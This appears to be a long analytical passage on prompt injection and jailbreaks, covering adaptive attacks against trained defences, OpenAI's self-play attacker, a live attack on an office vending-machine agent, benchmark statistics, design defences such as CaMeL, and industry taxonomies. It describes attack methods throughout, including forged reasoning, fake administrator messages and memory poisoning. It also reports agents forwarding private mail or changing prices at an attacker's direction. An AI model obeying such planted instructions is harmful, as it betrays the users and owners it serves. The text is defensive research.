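Each type of attack would need at least two independent tests. Psychologists have used this design since the 1950s to check whether two questionnaires measure the same trait. If tests of different attacks agreed almost as well as two tests of the same attack, that would strongly support the single-category view. If agreement were high within each type and low between types, that would justify scoring the types separately.

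Matching the requests is the hardest part, since jailbreaks usually ask for something forbidden and planted emails often ask for something routine. Testers could separate the effect of the request from the effect of its source by placing each request in the user's message in one run and in a stranger's email in the next. One request could be to write a phishing email, which the model should refuse whoever asks. Another could be to forward the sales report, which is acceptable from the user but not from the stranger. A model that refused the first request both times but carried out the second both times would be able to recognise a harmful request but not whether the sender was allowed to make it.

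## Whether training can remove the risk

If a model follows instructions from people who have no authority over it, its developer can train it to stop or design the surrounding software so that its mistakes do little harm. People who see these attacks as part of a single robustness problem expect training to help most, because they think the fault lies in the model and will shrink as models improve. Those who think the main problem is that the model misjudges whose instructions to follow expect some risk to remain after training, which only system design can contain.

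Under both views, some attacks can survive training, so the more informative questions are how well trained models resist attackers who adapt to them and whether system design stops the attacks that remain.

### Training on known attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the strongest evidence against trained defences. They attacked twelve defences of several types, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they did not tightly limit computing power.

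| How the defence works | Defence | Aimed at | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds markers to the prompt or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Injections | Above 95% |
| Adds an optimised safety prompt | RPO | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Trains the model on attacks | StruQ | Injections | Every case tested |
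| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | Injections | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injections | Above 90% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | Injections | 71% |
| Runs a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Injections | Every case tested |
| Runs a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | Injections | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

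The tests used different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI also used, but 96% of the attacks that a search program had adapted to the defence.

The three trained defences are models trained to resist prepared collections of attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on image classifiers, where training on weak or ready-made attacks also failed to generalise. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when a program kept searching for new attacks against the model during training, and even then only to the types of attack included in the search.

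Circuit Breakers is a defense against jailbreaks and MetaSecAlign is a defense against injections, yet both failed badly once attackers adapted, as the single-category view predicts. The study is weaker evidence that some of the risk would remain after any training, because it tested only training on a fixed collection of attacks. More thorough training might work better.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively did better than the search program. In the scenarios used to compare the two, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

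### Training against an attacker that learns

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, is an attempt to do for agents what worked best for images. Milad Nasr, the lead author of the October study, also worked on it. Wallace and colleagues trained it through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn by competing. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and one of the defending models.
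2. It chooses a place where the attacker may write, usually the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a secret key.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
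6. The attacker earns a reward if it causes a valid failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that they become more likely to repeat what earned a reward.

The defender's reward depends on finishing the task because otherwise a model could become safe by ignoring its email altogether. The validity check is meant to keep the attacker from winning by changing something that no real attacker could reach. GPT-Red could edit one tool result or a few ordinary files, but not a file of standing instructions from the user.

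In the min-max notation of adversarial training, the attacker approximates the inner maximum by searching for the most damaging change, and the defenders carry out the outer minimum. Nobody can check that the attacker found the worst attack available, so the inner maximum is only approximate.

The attacks also depended on which defenders the attacker trained against. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of it against nine different models, it looked for weaknesses specific to each, and attacks that beat one model often failed on others. Early in training, GPT-Red mostly told models to ignore their previous instructions. Later it began forging the models' own reasoning, the method Ye and colleagues discovered independently.

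OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. It then used GPT-Red to generate training material for GPT-5.6. On direct injections with forged reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, which rules out lost capability or excessive refusal as the reason for the higher resistance.

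To test whether the resistance generalised, Wallace and colleagues left three groups of material out of GPT-5.6's training: the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each type of task, and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these groups. Scoring errors meant that no model could reach 100%, but a good share of the unfamiliar attacks clearly still worked.

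This is good evidence that a model can learn to disregard text from people with no authority over it. It does not show that authority is irrelevant, because the training depended on it. Wallace and colleagues had to decide where a third party could write, and they rewarded the defenders for ignoring malicious instructions there. This trained the models to make the distinction that, according to the authority view, they lack.

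### The vending machine

Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-Red on an agent in daily use. Andon Labs built Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on the workplace chat service Slack, keeps track of stock, sets prices and orders goods. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulated copy to practise on, and three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed
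- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents
- cancel another customer's order

It achieved all three on the live agent. It changed the price by sending a message with invented details that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results in July 2026.

A simulated copy gives an attacker a large advantage, though an attacker targeting a widely sold product could often get a copy by buying the product. The test also used direct injection, with a customer writing to the agent, so it provides little evidence about attacks through planted emails.

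The vending machine is one of the clearest examples supporting the authority view. Slack records which account sends each message. If Vendy's harness had checked that account against a list of administrators before changing a price, the invented details would have made no difference, even if Vendy had accepted them as true. More training might have led Vendy to treat this message as suspicious, but the check would also stop a more convincing one.

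### What newer models resist

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attempts and Astra resisted 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of about eighteen.

These tests use GPT-Red, and Astra's training used the same approach, so a high score may partly reflect training against similar attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark helps check this by replaying attacks that people wrote in public competitions. It estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts at a scenario. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report results from it.

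| Model | Attacks in the benchmark | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,130 | Not given | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | 0.4% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | Not given | 27.0% | OpenAI |
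| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | Not given | 8.5% | OpenAI |

The first two rows raise doubts about OpenAI's method. Training on GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 much harder for GPT-Red to beat, but GPT-5.6 did almost no better than GPT-5.5 against other people's attacks. This comparison may understate the benefit of the training, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that OpenAI replayed from the 2025 competition, apart from one that the automatic grader misjudged, so the newer attacks were evidently harder.

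Astra's result is more encouraging, at 8.5% compared with Sol's 27.0%. However, OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not explain the whole difference.

Claude models do best on this benchmark. Anthropic tested Opus 5, released in July 2026, without added safeguards and found it much more resistant to attack than Opus 4.8, the previous model in the same line. With extended reasoning on, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in graphical computer use, and from 31.5% to 3.70% in a browser. Because the safeguards were off, the improvement must have come mainly from the model.

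Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the lowest rates in the table. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded model in November, so even these figures describe the previous version. Results also depend heavily on the attacks used. In the September document, Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.8%, when Gray Swan added newer scenarios and attacks.

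### Repeating a small chance

A 0.2% chance of success looks negligible, but an attacker can usually try again. If each of 15 attempts had an independent 0.2% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ = 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 0.030

That is about 3%, but Anthropic measured 2.0% for Opus 5. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

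As with Opus 4.5, the average covers scenarios of very different difficulty, so the attempts are not independent. The first version of the benchmark had 28 scenarios. If 27 of them never broke and attacks on the other one worked 5.6% of the time, the average for one attempt would be 5.6% divided by 28, or 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, the attacker would break the weak scenario 58% of the time, and the average across all 28 would be 2.1%.

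The real results are surely less lopsided than that, but for a given average chance of success, repeated attempts always help less when the chances are unequal. The effect is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rate of 3.1% for one attempt would imply 38% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate is 20.0%.

This is little reassurance to the company with the weak scenario. In the invented example, 27 companies would be safe and one would probably lose its data within 15 emails, but none of them could tell from the average which company was vulnerable.

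Two other features of real attacks make the benchmark figures too optimistic. The benchmark replays fixed attacks, but a real attacker can learn from each failure, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. An attacker can also target many victims. If an email has a 0.2% chance of fooling each assistant, sending it to 1,000 assistants would succeed about twice on average. If the assistants all run the same model, most emails may fool none of them and an occasional one may fool hundreds.

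A company may notice repeated attacks and block the sender. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get many tries at a known target without risking detection.

### A better attacker

Improving an attack can matter far more than repeating it. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns by trying to plant instructions in 40 coding scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. For the September tests, Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

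The original attacker succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, and the stronger one succeeded on 19.47%. For Opus 5, the rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was later scored on. But the models were the same in both tests, so the earlier figures greatly overstated how well they resist a determined attacker.

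The results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 can include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran these tests with a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifier flags. The stronger attacker succeeded on 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 had answered the request in every successful attempt. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

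That zero is some of the best evidence that a model can resist a strong attacker. It may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, though, because the classifier controlled which requests the model answered and may have sent the most dangerous ones elsewhere. The result also bears on whether the risks are separate, because a safeguard Anthropic had added against users seeking help with hacking exposed users to planted instructions in these coding tests by handing their work to a weaker model. On Gray Swan's competition benchmark, the handover made no noticeable difference.

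OpenAI does not expect training to remove the risk soon. In December 2025 it warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear in the near future, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Seven months later, after the GPT-Red results, Wallace and colleagues wrote that robustness "remains far from solved". Some risk therefore remains after training, as the authority view predicted, but it has been shrinking quickly, and no experiment has found a level below which it cannot fall.

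### Separating the plan from the mail

Developers can also add protection outside the model. In some products, Anthropic combines a probe that inspects tool results for planted instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both switched on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios. But the attackers wrote those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to either defence. Both defences also have to recognise an attack, and Nasr and colleagues showed how often an adaptive attacker can fool a detector.

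A stricter approach is to arrange the system so that nothing has to recognise the attack. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Five of the paper's authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the October study of failed defences. CaMeL develops an arrangement that Willison had suggested in 2023, and has three main parts:

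- **A privileged model** reads the user's request but none of the outside content. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
- **A quarantined model** reads the outside content and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or a summary. It cannot call any tools.
- **An interpreter** runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this record against a security policy before each tool call.

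If the sales manager asked this system to summarise her unread messages, the privileged model would write a program that fetches the messages, passes them to the quarantined model and displays the result. The stranger's sentence would reach only the quarantined model. It might fool that model completely, but the program has no step that sends mail, and nothing in an email can add one.

Separating the plan from the content is not enough when the plan itself uses outside data. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the sales report to the address in the finance director's latest email. An attacker who can tamper with that email could change the address. The interpreter therefore tracks where data came from. A policy might allow the report to go only to people who already have access to it, and the interpreter would then block a message to anyone else or ask the manager to confirm. Much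 like Hardy's capabilities, these records keep the right to use a tool attached to the person who granted it.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. In some of the lost tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads along the way. If a user asks an agent to work through a to-do file, for example, the privileged model has to write the plan without access to the file's contents. Most of the 41 defences that Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed handle such tasks poorly, and these tasks are a large part of what makes agents useful.

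Someone also has to write the policies. If they are too loose, the guarantee covers very little, and if they are too strict, the manager will get so many confirmation requests that she starts approving them without reading them.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL, but their kind of attack should be much less effective against it. Persuasive wording can fool the quarantined model, but that model has no power to act. To cause an unauthorised action, an attacker would need a gap in the policies or a bug in the interpreter, and programmers can fix either without retraining a model.

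### Lowering the agent's privileges

A simpler rule is to reduce the agent's privileges, whenever it reads a text, to those of the text's author. If *P*(*u*) is the set of actions that the user may take, and *P*(*a*₁) to *P*(*a*ₙ) are the sets of actions that the authors of the texts in the context window may take, then the agent may take only the actions in:

*P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*a*₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*a*ₙ)

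The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to every set. A stranger has no right to search the manager's mailbox or send mail from her account, so the assistant can't do either after reading the stranger's message. It can still show the manager a summary. If it had read only messages from a colleague with access to the sales report, it could open the report.

The rule resembles one Kenneth Biba described for ordinary computer systems in the 1970s, and it has the same drawback. Privileges only fall, so an assistant that starts the day by reading a newsletter can do very little afterwards. Developers can reduce the problem by giving each message to a separate, short-lived copy of the agent, or by clearing the context window before the agent does anything important. Either way, the agent loses information it might need.

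Both this rule and CaMeL work without improving the model, as expected under the authority view. They do almost nothing against jailbreaks. The manager's request for a fake bank email, for instance, involves no less privileged author whose rights could limit the agent's. Training helps against both kinds of attack, but limiting the agent's rights helps only when one person's text uses another person's authority. This difference is a stronger reason to separate the two risks than the fact that some injections still succeed after training.

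### False content in an authorised action

Containment still leaves some risk, because an attacker may be able to cause harm through actions the agent is authorised to take. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks an agent to search the web and prepare a PDF schedule for a children's flag-football camp. GPT-Red planted an instruction in a search result to include a line directing parents to wire their fees to a specified bank account. GPT-5.1 included the line in the schedule, while GPT-5.6 identified the injection and left the line out.

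CaMeL would probably not have prevented this. The user asked for a PDF based on material from the web, so she authorised a program that searches, extracts and writes. A policy that kept all web text out of the document would also have kept out the training drills she wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues accept that their design can't stop an attack that only changes what a text says, such as one that makes an assistant misreport an email. A better-trained model is the more useful defence against these attacks.

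Neither remedy helps much when the attacker plants a falsehood instead of an instruction, such as the wrong start time in the workshop notes. The harness would let the agent announce the wrong time, because the announcement itself is authorised. An invoice with a false account number poses the same problem for an agent that the manager has told to pay her suppliers. Accountants faced this problem long before language models existed, and they deal with it by phoning the supplier on a number they already have.

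## How current taxonomies classify these attacks

A company that discovers the forwarded sales report will need to record what went wrong. Several organisations publish taxonomies, or sets of named categories, that it could use. Most have a category that fits a planted email, but they differ in what else that category includes. Some put jailbreaks in the same category, and others have categories that cover both the planted email and a mistake the assistant makes without being attacked.

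Much of the disagreement arises because some taxonomies classify what attackers do, some classify software flaws, and others classify the ways an AI system fails.

### What the attacker did

NIST has published two editions of a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The 2023 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), lists four goals that attackers of generative models may have: disrupting the service (availability), making the system produce what they want (integrity), obtaining private information (privacy), and turning the system to their own purposes (abuse).

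That edition defines a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection for the purpose of abuse. Willison, who defines the two as separate attacks, objected that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, largely fixes this. It introduces a broader category, the direct prompting attack, for any attack by the system's main user. This category includes jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, which can overlap, though neither contains the other. The glossary now defines prompt injection as exploiting the combination of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, which is very close to Willison's definition.

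The new edition is not fully consistent, though. Its index still uses "prompt injection" for all direct attacks. A passage on indirect injection also lists jailbreaking as a technique, although the glossary limits the term to attacks by the user. Two people using this edition to count jailbreaks could reasonably get different totals.

The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection under both editions, but it is less clear which of the attacker's goals it falls under. The 2025 edition's examples of a privacy compromise include a model in an email program that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, which is almost the manager's case. It also lists hijacking an agent to perform the attacker's task under integrity. The sales report case fits both categories. If the stranger had instead asked the assistant to accept a meeting invitation, only integrity would apply, even though the model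 would have made the same error.

The fourth goal also changed between editions. The 2023 edition calls it abuse and covers anyone who repurposes a system for their own ends, which describes the stranger well. The 2025 edition replaces abuse with "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions the system's owner has imposed. That definition fits a jailbreak much better than a planted email.

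NIST's 2023 edition covered agents in one list item, together with plugins and functions. The 2025 edition has a short section on them, which explains that agents are open to the same direct and indirect injections as other systems, and that their tools create additional risks, such as running an attacker's code. NIST therefore treats an unauthorised action as a possible result of a known attack. People who see a single robustness problem make the same argument when they say that consequences depend on what the model is connected to.

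Neither edition has a separate category for robustness, which is NIST's term for the ability to withstand all these attacks. The scheme excludes errors that occur without an attacker, so the missing category is not good evidence for the single-category view. The scheme also separates predictive systems from generative ones, with altered images under "evasion" in the predictive half and prompt injection in the generative half. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes a comment that tells a spam classifier it is not spam, which could go in either half when the classifier is a language model.

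MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains reference catalogues for security teams, classifies the individual steps of an attack in its ATLAS catalogue. ATLAS grew out of a list of threats that Microsoft drew up in 2020 with MITRE and 11 other organisations. It has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking, and it divides prompt injection into direct and indirect kinds.

In ATLAS, the manager's case is an indirect prompt injection followed by the theft of data through one of the agent's tools. Recording both steps is more informative than a single label because it shows how the attacker got in and what left the company. But ATLAS lists attackers' steps and has no entry for the harness's failure to check who had asked for the email, so a company could log the whole attack correctly and still not know what to repair.

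### What was wrong with the software

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is better suited to that question because it lists flaws that programmers build into software. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products that combine outside text with a prompt so that the model can't tell that text from the developer's instructions. CWE classifies this flaw as a form of command injection, in the same broad family as SQL injection.

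David C of the NCSC warned against this comparison. The title illustrates the problem because it suggests a standard fix that doesn't exist for language models. Neutralising input usually means removing or marking the characters that a program would treat as part of a command. A prompt has no such characters, since any ordinary sentence can work as an instruction.

CWE-1426 covers a different flaw, the failure to check a generative model's output against the product's policies, and it describes the harness's mistake fairly well. An older entry, CWE-1039, covers recognition systems that mishandle altered inputs such as doctored images. CWE therefore separates adversarial examples from prompt injection, and the sales report can fall under two flaws that different engineers might have to fix.

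OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, makes a similar division. In its 2025 list for language-model applications, OWASP ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency sixth. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP gives the example of a mail assistant that only has to summarise messages but uses a plug-in that can also send them. A planted email then gets the assistant to forward private mail to the attacker.

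The manager's case therefore belongs under both entries, because prompt injection led the model to try to send the report and excessive agency allowed it to. Excessive agency applies whatever caused the model's error, so it would also cover an assistant that misread the manager's request and sent the report with no attacker involved. OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, a choice that Willison criticised in NIST's scheme.

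The list has no entry for robustness. Its misinformation entry covers false output that looks credible, but no entry would fit well for an assistant that skips half the manager's messages because she asked for "the gist". Omitting robustness is reasonable in a list of security risks, but it means readers can't tell from the list whether prompt injection and ordinary brittleness have anything in common.

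According to Akamai, a security company, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list keeps prompt injection in first place, broadens the definition of where attacks can enter, and puts more emphasis on agents. OWASP has also published a second list for agentic applications. Its first entry, as reproduced in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, is "Agent Goal Hijack".

*OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack*, by the security company Adversa AI, explains this entry as an attacker manipulating an agent's objectives so that it secretly follows the attacker's instructions instead of doing what the user intended. Adversa AI names email as one route and calls the result a total loss of control over the system. The manager's assistant fits this description only partly. It followed the stranger's instruction but also wrote a good summary of her messages, so she lost control of one action, not the whole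 system.

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* advises companies to use both lists as soon as a system can call a tool. It notes that each agentic entry refers back to the language-model list, because autonomy turns "a model-layer weakness into an operational one". On this account, the agentic list adds no new cause for the sales report and mainly gives the injection another name, based on its effect. A company that followed the advice would record one email under prompt injection, excessive agency and agent goal hijack, so anyone who later added up the entries would count three problems.

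### How the system failed

Microsoft's taxonomy classifies system failures, and it has changed more than any other. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides 17 failures by intent. An adversary causes the 11 intentional ones. In the other six, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without any adversary. Microsoft changed its company-wide process for developing secure software to use these categories.

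Dividing failures by intent separates some that involve the same input and the same error. When a model misreads a noisy X-ray, the failure is a perturbation attack if an attacker added the noise, but a "common corruption", in the unintentional half of the scheme, if the noise came from a poor sensor. General robustness covers both, so it has no single place in the scheme.

Investigators may also not know what anyone intended. Willison's documentation chatbot began to talk like a gerbil because of an innocent line in release notes. If a prankster had written the same line, the failure would have been intentional, although the chatbot would have behaved the same way.

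The scheme predates prompt injection, and its closest category is reprogramming, in which a specially made query gets a system to do a task its creator never intended. In the example given, researchers made an image classifier count squares.

For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues also recorded whether the attacker violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. They answered no for seven attacks, including perturbation and reprogramming, and yes for four, such as tampering with a model before a customer downloads it. The stranger's email would presumably also get a "no", since anybody may write to the manager. But this column covers only the attacker's access, so a company could fill it in correctly and still miss that the assistant exceeded its authority, which the authority view regards as the central failure.

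### Microsoft's scheme for agents

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi et al.). It replaced the division by intent with two others. The first separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The second separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing failures, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. Microsoft later described existing failures as "materially amplified".

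| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|

| Novel | 6 failures, including agent compromise and multi-agent jailbreaks | 4 failures, including agents that put their objective ahead of users' safety |
| Existing | 10 failures, including cross-domain prompt injection, memory poisoning, bypassed human approval and excessive agency | 7 failures, including misinterpreted instructions and requests for consent that users can't understand |

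Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "cross-domain prompt injection", so the stranger's email is an existing security failure. Bryan and colleagues nevertheless call this type of attack potentially the most significant failure mode for agents. They therefore treat the main attack on agents as an old one with worse effects.

Agent compromise, which the taxonomy classes as novel, is harder to distinguish from it. Agent compromise means giving an existing agent new instructions or a replacement model that an attacker controls. The stranger's sentence was also a new instruction controlled by an attacker. In the taxonomy's example of agent compromise, a jailbreak makes an agent reject every later request, including those from other users. The difference therefore seems to be how long the attacker's influence lasts, but the definitions don't make this explicit.

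The scheme lists effects separately from failures, which helps classify the manager's case. One effect is "agent action abuse", in which the agent keeps its original purpose but also serves the attacker's. This describes an assistant that writes the summary and sends the report. The Atlas agent that sent a resignation letter never wrote the out-of-office reply its user wanted, so it is closer to another effect, "agent misalignment". Both cases began with a planted email, so a scheme that recorded only causes would not distinguish them.

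The distinction between safety and security is less helpful. In one of the taxonomy's examples, an agent asks for permission to send an email without saying who will receive it or what it contains. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to the wrong people. This counts as a safety failure. If an attacker instead floods the user with requests until they approve one without reading it, this counts as a security failure, specifically a bypass of human approval. Either label would fit if the manager's assistant had asked her, just as vaguely, whether it could send the stranger's email.

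Similarly, it is a safety failure if an agent misinterprets a user who says "get rid of it" about one record and deletes the whole table, but a security failure if the agent deletes the table because of a planted email. In these cases the category depends on whether there is an attacker, much as it did in 2019.

Bryan and colleagues' taxonomy has no entry for general robustness because they left out failures that agents inherit from their models, unless the agent setting adds something new. As a result, it has a category for multi-agent jailbreaks but not for the jailbreak of a single agent.

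The taxonomy's case study shows how one attack can cross several categories. The testers built an email assistant on GPT-4o, now an old model, and let it decide what to store in its memory. A planted email caused it to store an instruction to forward messages about the company's code to an outsider. The assistant later forwarded four out of ten emails about the code, and it had not checked its memory before responding to the other six. When the testers changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory, it forwarded more than 80% of them.

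The attack began as a cross-domain prompt injection, became memory poisoning and ended in agent action abuse. Ten emails are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the rise is large. It came from a change that a vendor might make to improve the product, and none of the attack's labels reflects that change.

### The seven categories added in 2026

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of attacking deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven new categories:

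- Agentic supply chain compromise, in which a third-party component, such as a tool description, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking, in which instructions that seem to serve the task quietly redirect the agent's goal.
- Inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to the agent that assigns the work.
- Visual attacks on computer-use agents, for example through text too small for a person to read.
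- Session context contamination, in which material introduced early in a session biases later steps.
- Abuse of plug-ins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools.
- Capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals details such as the names of its tools or what triggers a request for human approval.

Several of these categories differ mainly in where the attacker puts the instructions. On the authority view, obeying a command in a tool description, on a screen or in a plug-in's output is the same failure, because the command's author has no right to direct the agent. Microsoft still has practical reasons to separate them. A tester who has checked an agent's mailbox has learned little about its plug-ins, and researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.

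Microsoft says it added goal hijacking because the first version of its taxonomy did not sufficiently distinguish how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker wants it to pursue. An attacker can redirect an agent without fully compromising it. For example, an agent comparing suppliers might read a catalogue containing instructions that lead it to favour the attacker's firm. The agent would still use only its normal tools and appear to finish the comparison as requested.

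The distinction is sound, but the stranger's email doesn't fit neatly on either side of it. The request looked like routine business, as in goal hijacking, but the assistant never gave up its goal of summarising the mail, so agent action abuse is still the better description. OWASP's nearly identical term, agent goal hijack, adds to the confusion. Adversa AI describes it as a total loss of control, while Microsoft uses goal hijacking for agents that are not fully compromised. Two companies that each reported ten goal hijacks could therefore be describing quite different events.

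Microsoft also compares inter-agent trust escalation to Hardy's confused deputy, except that language causes the confusion instead of system calls. Hardy's idea applies equally well to an assistant that uses the manager's permissions for a stranger, but Microsoft's new categories mention it only for cases where one agent deceives another.

Capability disclosure is a minor problem that can become a category of its own when a model is deployed as an agent. A chatbot that reveals its instructions mostly embarrasses its owner, but an agent that does so may tell an attacker which tools to target. The testers often obtained these details just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on them.

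Cross-domain prompt injection was still the testers' most reliable way into a system, and bypassing human approval was the failure they exploited most consistently. Some attacks began with outside text and ended with stolen data, with no human involved after the agent started. Microsoft gives no rates for these findings. It warns that tests of the model alone will miss several of the new failures, because no single step looks clearly wrong. This is a good reason to test agents as whole systems, whether or not the model's underlying error is new.

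### What risk it represents

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other taxonomies and sorts them into seven domains. The planted email belongs in the privacy and security domain, under attacks on AI systems. "Lack of capability or robustness" is in a different domain, with other failures and limitations of AI.

Of these schemes, the repository has the most distinct category for robustness, and it puts prompt injection in a different one. But this is weak evidence for the authority view, because the robustness category combines fragile models with models that aren't good enough at a task, and the security category also includes attacks unrelated to authority.

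The other part of the scheme records causes, including whether a human or an AI caused the risk and whether the outcome was intended. The sales report leak could plausibly be classified in two ways, as caused by the stranger, a human who wanted the report, or by the assistant, an AI that sent it without intending a leak. This ambiguity matters less for the repository, which organises risks that documents describe in general terms. A company that used the scheme for its incident log would need a rule for choosing between the two.

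### Where AI companies report their tests

AI companies also classify these attacks in their system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI groups the attacks by type of weakness, putting jailbreaks and prompt injection together under robustness. Anthropic groups them by the setting in which the model works, reporting prompt injection under agentic safety, along with user requests for an agent to do something harmful.

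OpenAI groups planted instructions with jailbreaks under one heading, and Anthropic groups them with harmful requests to agents. The audit by Wang, Han and colleagues gives some reason to be wary of both groupings, because it found only a weak link within each pair, among a small set of older models.

The headings do little harm as long as the companies publish separate results under them. The bigger problem for a buyer is that the companies divide those results differently. OpenAI separates direct from indirect injection, while Anthropic separates coding, computer use and browsing. A company choosing a model for an email assistant would look under robustness in one card and agentic safety in the other, and might find no test of email in either.

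### Three incidents with different causes

The disagreements are easiest to see by comparing three incidents. In the first, the stranger's email gets the assistant to send the sales report. In the second, a user jailbreaks the assistant into writing the fake bank email. In the third, the assistant misreads a request from the manager and sends the report to an outsider, with no attacker involved.

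NIST and ATLAS put the first two incidents in different categories and have no category for the third. OWASP's entry for prompt injection covers both of the first two. Microsoft's 2025 scheme puts the first under security and the third under safety, and has no specific entry for the second. The MIT repository would probably put the first under attacks on AI systems, the second under fraud, and the third under lack of capability or robustness.

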